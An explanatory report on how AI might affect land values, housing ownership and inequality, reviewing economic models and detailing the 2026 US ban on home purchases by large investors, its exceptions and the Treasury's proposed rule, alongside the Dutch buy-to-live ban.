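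In *Land, Wealth, Inequality and Taxation*, a survey of research on urban land, Trannoy concludes that limits on borrowing affect who wins land at auction and that only an inheritance can make up for being refused credit. If wages became a smaller part of people's incomes, fewer families could borrow against their wages, and inherited money would matter more.

Economists who study advanced AI disagree mainly about whether wages would fall at all. In Korinek and Suh's *AGI Scenarios* (2024), wages stay high as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below a threshold, because workers are scarce compared with machines. Above the threshold, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine would, so wages fall to match, even though people still do some of the tasks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which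 some human thinking remains essential to production and becomes the bottleneck, so inequality rises at first and then declines towards its earlier level. The two models differ on an assumption about technology that nobody can yet check.

### Land in economic models of AI

For most of history, land limited how much people could produce. Korinek's lecture *The economics of transformative AI* describes how the Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input instead, and how AI could reverse this if machines can reproduce what workers do. Models differ on whether landowners would then gain, even though nobody can manufacture more land.

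*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes an economy in which machines do virtually all valuable work and output comes from capital, which people can build more of, and a fixed factor such as land.

output = productivity × capital^γ × land^(1 − γ)

Under this formula, landowners always receive a share 1 − γ of total output, or 5% if γ is 0.95. If output grows tenfold, total land rents do too, and so does rent per acre, because the amount of land is fixed. The constant share comes from the form of the equation and is not a finding. If businesses found it harder to replace land with machines than the formula assumes, land's share would rise as machines multiplied.

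In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a tax on machines discourages people from building them, but a tax on the rent of unimproved land can't reduce the amount of land. They find that if the government can't tax consumption as much as it would like, it should raise the tax on land rent until people who own more land no longer tend to have more to spend. They expect such taxes to become more valuable as wages shrink, but warn that governments find it hard to separate the value of land from the value of the buildings on it.

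In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital and labour have so far needed each other. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so when the rich built up more capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. They assume that full automation ends this, because robots can operate the other machines. They forecast that owners of capital would then receive nearly all income, and that those who began richest, saved most and took suitable risks would eventually own almost everything unless governments taxed capital heavily. Trammell and Patel don't say when full automation will arrive.

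Trammell and Patel expect very little of this concentration to affect ordinary houses. A cheap house plays no part in producing computers, robots or energy, and the very rich don't want it for themselves. They might bid for the world's finest beach but would ignore the million or so houses around Kansas City. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which suggests that most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in future. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel think land's share may rise greatly only at a late stage, when solar panels and robot factories fill the available space.

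This forecast implies that wealth could become extremely concentrated while ownership of ordinary homes changed little. That would hardly protect poorer families. Homes make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, so their wealth would fall behind that of people who own shares. The argument about location seems less secure. People might still pay to live near relatives, good schools or a pleasant city centre even if they no longer travelled to work, and AI can't create more land in those places. A steady 5% share would also mean much higher rents if total income grew many times over.

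High returns elsewhere could even make houses less attractive to investors. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% in a fully automated economy. If investors could earn 20% a year from robot factories, the example house would be worth $240,000 to them only if its rental income were growing by 14% a year. At 2% growth it would be worth $14,400 ÷ (0.20 − 0.02) = $80,000. Capital owners would have much more money, but other investments would return more than houses, at least until land became scarce enough for rents to rise quickly.

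The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes part of the argument that more capable AI would concentrate ownership. He finds it plausible that machines will replace workers more easily, but objects that the argument describes technology and leaves out supply and demand for capital. Returns to capital also depend on how much people choose to save and invest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. For land, the most important assumption is probably that being near other people will lose its value.

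### When cheaper goods raise the price of land

Even without assuming full automation, AI could raise land prices by making everything else cheap. People who spend less on software, clothes and furniture have more left to bid for a house in a good place. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, worked out when this happens, in a model with one good that AI makes, one good in fixed supply, such as land, and ordinary goods. In the simplest version:

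total rent on land = (β ÷ γ) × (M − spending on the AI-made good)

Here β and γ measure how strongly people want land and ordinary goods, and M is the economy's total stock of ordinary goods. Suppose β and γ are equal, M is 100 and people spend 40 on the AI-made good, so land rent is 60. If AI then cuts the price of its good by three-quarters and people buy twice as much, they spend only 20 and rent rises to 80. If they buy four times as much, they still spend 40 and rent stays at 60. If they buy six times as much, they spend 60 and rent falls to 40. Rent rises only when total spending on the AI-made good falls, which in this example means people buy less than four times as much.

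Song also shows that when β and γ are equal, each person's share of land use is the average of their share of spending power (before rent on land) and their share of land ownership. A wealthy group with 30% of the spending power and 20% of the land would therefore use 25% of the land. If AI raised the group's share of spending power to 50%, it would use 35% of the land without buying any land or software. This is the clearest version of the argument that higher capital incomes alone can push other people out of good locations.

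Under the same formula, land reform that divides land equally could make access more unequal. This would happen if the people who own much of the land have little other income, as some retired farmers do, because their land offsets their low incomes. In one of Song's simulations, where incomes and land initially cancelled out exactly, equal division raised the Gini coefficient for access (0 when everyone has the same, close to 1 when one person has everything) from zero to about 0.12.

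All of Song's numbers come from simulations, and the model leaves out building, moving house and credit, all of which matter for housing. Builders would respond to higher prices, as they did in Coven's model of Georgia, and families might move to cheaper places. The rent formula is still useful because it identifies something statisticians could measure, namely whether total spending on AI-made goods rises or falls.

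For farmland, the two ways of gaining could combine. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* argues that AI could come to use scarce inputs such as land better than people do, and so draw them away. If an AI-run farm cleared $275 an acre instead of $250 on the 80-acre field described earlier, its owner could pay $733,000 for the field instead of $667,000 and still earn a 3% yield. A neighbouring farmer could match that price with the same AI if it was for sale and worked on a farm of that size.

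### Telling the two explanations apart

If large owners start buying more houses, researchers won't be able to tell from county records alone whether the cause is lower running costs or richer investors. Other measurements would help, because the two causes would have different effects.

| What to measure | If AI makes houses cheaper to run | If AI enriches owners of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs per house, at landlords that adopt AI and at similar ones that don't | Fall at the adopters | No difference |
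| Purchases by one landlord in cities where it adopts AI early and late | Rise first in the early cities | No difference |
| Prices of empty plots and holiday homes that nobody lets | Little change | Rise |
| Buyers who gain the most homes | Landlords | Wealthy people and funds of every kind |
| Wages as a share of national income | Little change | Fall |

The best evidence on running costs would come from a comparison like Raymond's study of county records. If a landlord introduced a leasing assistant in Dallas a year before Phoenix, it would have the same shareholders and lenders in both cities, so a difference in vacancies or costs during that year would more likely come from the software. The comparison would be misleading if the landlord chose Dallas first because costs were already falling there. Comparing different companies is harder because those that adopt AI early may also have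 the most money.

For capital incomes, Song suggests tracking real spending on AI-made goods and the rents on things in fixed supply. The two should move in opposite directions if the model is right. Linked records of each household's income, land and housing would show whether people with rising capital incomes were taking up more of the land. A fall in interest rates would also raise the price of plots and holiday homes, so researchers would need to account for any change in rates. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell also discusses how to measure whether capital is beginning to reproduce itself, which his forecast requires.

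The observations available in 2026 fit neither explanation well. Running costs at the largest landlord are rising, and the biggest owners have been selling more houses than they buy. The new law makes the first explanation harder to test in the United States, because landlords over the 350-house limit can't legally buy more houses even if they become more efficient. Researchers could instead study landlords just below the limit, or countries with no such law.

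## Laws that limit purchases by large investors

The 350-house limit on American landlords comes from section 1001 of the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, which Congress passed in June 2026. The ban on buying more houses starts on 7 January 2027, so nobody can measure its effects yet. For now, the evidence comes from the text of the act, economists' models and a Dutch ban that began in 2022.

### From an executive order to a law

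On 7 January 2026, President Trump announced that he would ban large institutional investors from buying more single-family homes. Executive Order 14376 followed on 20 January and, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), declared that such investors should not acquire homes that families could otherwise buy. An executive order instructs federal agencies, not private buyers, so Trump told the Treasury to define the terms and gave several housing agencies 60 days to issue guidance. The White House wanted Congress to turn the policy into law with a cutoff of 100 homes, as the housing news site ResiClub reported in *White House sets 100-home ownership cutoff in proposed institutional homebuying 'ban'*, but Congress settled on 350.

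In March the Senate passed a stricter version of the bill, which would have let investors buy some houses under exceptions but required them to sell those houses within seven years. NAHB (2026), the home builders' trade association, says this requirement could have cut construction of rental houses by as much as 40,000 a year. The House removed the requirement in May. In June the Senate passed the final text by 85 votes to 5 and the House by 358 to 32, according to the law firm Goodwin's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026).

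Trump cancelled the signing ceremony and declined to sign the housing bill, in protest at the Senate's failure to pass an unrelated bill. Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law if the president neither signs nor returns it within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. The housing bill became law this way on 11 July.

The purchase ban and its penalties start on 7 January 2027, 180 days after enactment, under subsection (f) of section 1001. *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president's signature* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that most of the act's other provisions took effect in July 2026, which is probably why some news reports gave that month for the ban. The same subsection repeals the ban after 15 years, on 7 January 2042. (National Law Review gives 20 December 2041, which does not fit the text.) Large investors must also report their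 holdings to the housing department, HUD, every year, and that duty has no end date.

### Who the ban covers

The ban applies to companies, funds, partnerships and other for-profit entities that invest in, rent out or manage single-family homes and control at least 350 of them. Congress counted any building with one or two dwellings as a single-family home, except manufactured homes. The ban does not cover public bodies or non-profits, and it seems not to cover a person who owns 400 houses in their own name.

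A company controls a house if it owns the house, makes the main investment decisions about it, or holds more than 25% of any class of the owner's shares, unless the company is only a passive investor. Entities that act "in concert" must add their houses together. These tests should stop a landlord from escaping the ban by splitting 1,000 houses among ten subsidiaries.

The count leaves out houses that an investor buys after 11 July 2026 under one of the act's exceptions, which matters most for companies just below the limit. A company with 300 houses can buy 50 more from families before the ban applies to it. One exception covers houses bought from smaller investors until January 2029. On a plain reading, the company could buy 2,000 houses from small landlords by then and still count as owning 300.

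The maximum penalty for an illegal purchase is $1 million or three times the price of the house, whichever is greater. For a $426,000 house, the average price of those Invitation Homes sold in early 2026, the maximum would be about $1.28 million. If an illegal purchase earned a company $12,000, a 1.2% chance of a $1 million fine would cancel the gain. Large landlords are therefore much more likely to use the exceptions than to break the ban.

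### What large investors can still buy

| Purchase by an investor over the limit | Allowed from 7 January 2027? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary house in good repair, from the family living there | No, unless it becomes part of a homeownership programme |
| A newly built house to let | Yes |
| A house that fails the local building code | Yes, if the investor repairs it and spends at least 15% of the price on improvements |
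| A house to renovate and resell | Yes, if nobody rents it before the sale |
| A house from another investor over the limit | Yes, if the seller owned it on 11 July 2026 or bought it legally afterwards |
| A house from a smaller investor | Only until 7 January 2029 |
| A house that a borrower loses through default | Yes, for lenders and others with a legal claim to it |
| A new, renovated or converted house in a community for people aged 55 or over | Yes |

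Investors do not have to sell houses they already own. They can also keep houses they buy under the exceptions for as long as they like, the lawyer Christopher Jaarda notes in *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026).

With these exceptions, the ban limits sales from families to companies much more than it limits concentration among landlords. Yet in Coven's model of Georgia, large companies took more houses from small landlords than from families. Large investors can keep buying from small landlords for two more years, and they can buy each other's houses for as long as the ban lasts. Two of the five largest landlords could merge without breaking the ban, although antitrust law would still apply.

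Houses could also still pass from families to large landlords through instant buyers. The ban covers an instant buyer that controls 350 houses at once, but it allows that company to buy a house to renovate and resell. A large landlord can then buy the house, because the instant buyer acquired it legally. Zillow sold houses to Pretium in much the same way in 2021. The Treasury has proposed clarifying the rules on transfers between large investors, which could stop such sales.

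The loosest exception is for a "program to boost homeownership". Congress required the landlord to offer to report rent payments to credit agencies, give tenants the right of first refusal, and give them a 30-day "first look" before a sale. Money towards a purchase is optional, since the law says only that the programme "may" include it. Read literally, the exception would let a company buy an ordinary house from a family, offer its tenant these terms and never sell. Reporting rent costs little, and a right of first refusal costs nothing until the owner wants to sell. If the Treasury and the courts accepted that reading, the ban would stop very few purchases.

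### The Treasury's proposed rule

The Treasury published a proposed rule on 22 October 2026. According to Reason's *Under Proposed Treasury Rule* (2026), it would generally require landlords in a homeownership programme to give tenants financial help to buy, which would make the loosest exception much harder to use. Congress allowed the Treasury to write regulations but not to amend the act's definitions, so a landlord could argue in court that the Treasury cannot change the act's "may" to "must".

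The proposal also sets tests for the other main exceptions. A house counts as built to let only if no owner has ever lived in it, a tenant lives there, and the investor buys it within 18 months of the certificate that allows people to move in. The renovation exception applies only to houses that had major building code violations, which the investor must repair.

The 15% test would exclude many of the repairs that large landlords usually make. For a house bought at $205,000, the minimum would be $30,750, while Amherst's average spending on repairs was $28,000. NAHB asked the Treasury to count permits, design, project management and contractors' overheads, and $2,750 of these costs would bring Amherst's average up to the minimum. The house would still have to fail the building code, which few newer houses in good repair do.

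Builders object most to the 18-month window. NAHB argues that it would exclude rentals built before the law, split estates that builders complete in stages, and leave fewer possible buyers for lenders to count on. A builder with 200 rental houses that finished an estate in 2027 and let it for three years could not sell it to a large landlord in 2030, because the sale would come too late for the build-to-rent exception and the exception for purchases from smaller investors would have ended. A builder with 5,000 rental houses could sell an identical estate at any age, because sales between large investors would remain legal. The window would favour the largest builders, which supports NAHB's claim that small and mid-sized firms would suffer most.

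In other comments, Greystar, the apartment manager, asked the Treasury to drop the 18-month limit and protect the status of passive investors, according to Targeted News Service. The American Investment Council, which represents private equity firms, wanted safe harbours, meaning conditions that guarantee a purchase is legal. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, a campaign group, objected that the proposal expands loopholes. Representative Maxine Waters, one of the law's main sponsors, welcomed the proposal but urged the Treasury to prevent investors from getting round the ban, according to *Treasury Proposes Single-Family Investment Rules as Administration Pursues Housing Affordability Measures* by the Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group.

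The rule was still a proposal in early December. The ban doesn't depend on it, so large investors may have to rely on the act alone in January. Goodwin had warned in July that this was likely.

### The Dutch ban

The Netherlands has a stricter law. Since January 2022, Dutch cities have been able to choose neighbourhoods where buyers of cheaper homes may not let them out for the first four years. *Buy-to-Live vs. Buy-to-Let* (Francke, Hans and colleagues, 2023) compares neighbourhoods with and without the ban, before and after it began. This removes the effect of anything that changed the whole market at once, such as mortgage rates.

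Investors bought fewer homes where the ban applied, and first-time buyers bought more. The ban had no clear effect on house prices or on how likely a home was to sell. Rents rose by about 4% in Rotterdam. The ban also changed who lived in these neighbourhoods, because tenants of investors' homes tended to be younger and poorer than the people who bought instead, and were more likely to have a migration background.

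House prices may have stayed the same because other buyers were willing to pay nearly as much as investors. In the earlier example of three bidders, if the highest bidder is an investor and a ban removes them, the price falls from about $232,000 to about $228,000, or 1.7%. With ten bidders offering similar amounts, the drop would be too small to detect, though the ban would still change who got the house.

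The Dutch results apply only partly to the United States. The Dutch ban applies to a person letting one flat as well as to a fund with thousands, so small landlords could not replace large ones. In the United States they can, so limits on large investors should raise rents less and add fewer homeowners. Housing associations also own most Dutch rented homes, so the private rental market is small, and a drop in investor purchases could change rents there more than in an American suburb.

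### Large investors' sales in 2026

Large American landlords were already selling before Congress acted. According to BatchData, the largest owners sold more houses than they bought in nine quarters going back to early 2024, two years before Trump's announcement. The number of houses they listed for sale more than doubled between February and July 2026, while Congress was debating the bill.

The law may have caused some of that increase, but there are other explanations. Owners of all kinds list more houses in spring and summer. Invitation Homes' sales suggest that many houses were also worth more to families than to a landlord. The law could also discourage sales, because from January a company that sells an ordinary house will find it hard to buy a similar one. A company that wanted more such houses had a reason to buy them before the ban began, yet the largest owners were net sellers in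 the last quarter BatchData covers.

NAHB reports that builders started an estimated 16% fewer houses to rent out. Purchases of new rental houses are the ones Congress most clearly meant to protect. In another letter to the Treasury, NMHC, the apartment owners' association, and other industry groups asked the department to confirm quickly that these rental developments were exempt. Uncertainty about the rules could have delayed some projects, as could high interest rates. NAHB's members build these houses, so it has an interest in blaming the rules.

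While these laws limit purchases, HUD made developments of rental houses eligible in October for federally insured loans on the same general terms as apartment buildings, according to the Real Estate Roundtable. Large landlords will therefore find it harder to buy houses from families but easier to finance new ones.

### Who would buy the houses instead

Coven's estimates imply that for every 100 purchases the ban prevented, families would own about 23 more homes, small landlords would keep about 42, and builders would build about 35 fewer, assuming that preventing purchases reverses their effects. Owners of at least 1,000 houses make about 3% of purchases, so even a ban that stopped all of these would add fewer than one owner-occupied home for every 100 houses sold. The ban's exceptions and the companies' recent sales probably make the effect smaller still.

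The objection that smaller landlords will replace large ones is therefore mostly correct, and Realtor.com described this happening in the first half of 2026. Replacing one company that owns 40 houses in a neighbourhood with 20 landlords who own two each does not help a family that wants to buy, but it does reduce concentration and may help tenants. In Barbieri and Dobbels' simulation of Atlanta, rents were lowest when small landlords owned the companies' houses. However, an investor with 349 houses is not small, and small landlords may lack the money for repairs.

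A fall in the number of rentals harms tenants more. When Barbieri and Dobbels simulated families owning and living in all of the companies' houses, average rent rose by $104 a month, or 4.6%, close to the increase in Rotterdam. Their model also predicted a 6% fall in house prices, which the Dutch researchers did not find. The American ban would act much more slowly, because it does not itself take any house off the rental market. Rents would rise only as large landlords sold houses to families and could not replace them.

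Gayed (2026), in *The Treasury Home-Buying Ban Locks In the Biggest Landlords*, makes the opposite complaint, that the law protects large companies from competition. Those companies keep their houses and the savings from owning many close together, while a new company can't build a similar portfolio by buying ordinary houses from families. It could still buy a whole portfolio from an existing landlord, build its own estates or, until 2029, buy from small landlords. But each option takes a lot of money at once, so the ban should make access to capital more important for anyone trying to join the largest owners.

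Large investors must report to HUD how many houses they control and the city and state of each, except in cities where they own ten or fewer. These reports should provide better evidence, since they would show holdings that companies now hide behind subsidiaries. Congress also told GAO to report on the ban's effects by January 2029 and by January 2037. The first report will cover only the two years in which large investors can still buy from smaller ones, so it may show little change in concentration among landlords.

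### Limits on size and limits on speed

Section 1001 contains nothing about software. Companies can still use programs to find, value and bid for any house they can legally buy. Separate laws cover rent-setting software.

The ban could still make search software less useful to the largest landlords. It mainly blocks purchases of ordinary houses in good repair, which valuation models price best. New estates need little searching, since a company can negotiate with the builder, and houses that fail the building code are hard for a model to value. Investors below the limit can still buy ordinary houses and rent search programs from suppliers such as Entera and HouseCanary. The ban may therefore shift algorithmic buying to mid-sized investors without reducing it much.

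A supplier could serve 30 investors with 349 houses each, 10,470 in all. If it only recommends houses, it probably controls none of them under the act. If it decides what to buy on its clients' behalf, it might count as controlling all 10,470, because Congress included companies with "primary authority" over investment decisions. AI agents could make it hard to tell recommending from deciding, because an investor who approves every recommendation without reading it still has the authority but hardly uses it.

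A waiting period limits software-driven buying more directly. Since July 2025, New York State has barred investors that manage pooled money and own ten or more one- or two-family houses from making an offer on such a house during its first 90 days on the market. Section 1001 does not override state rules of this kind. Amherst's 12-hour offers would be illegal there, and a program that spots a bargain on the day of listing would be of little use, because another buyer would usually have bought the house before the 90 days ended. The investor could still pay cash for houses that remained unsold.
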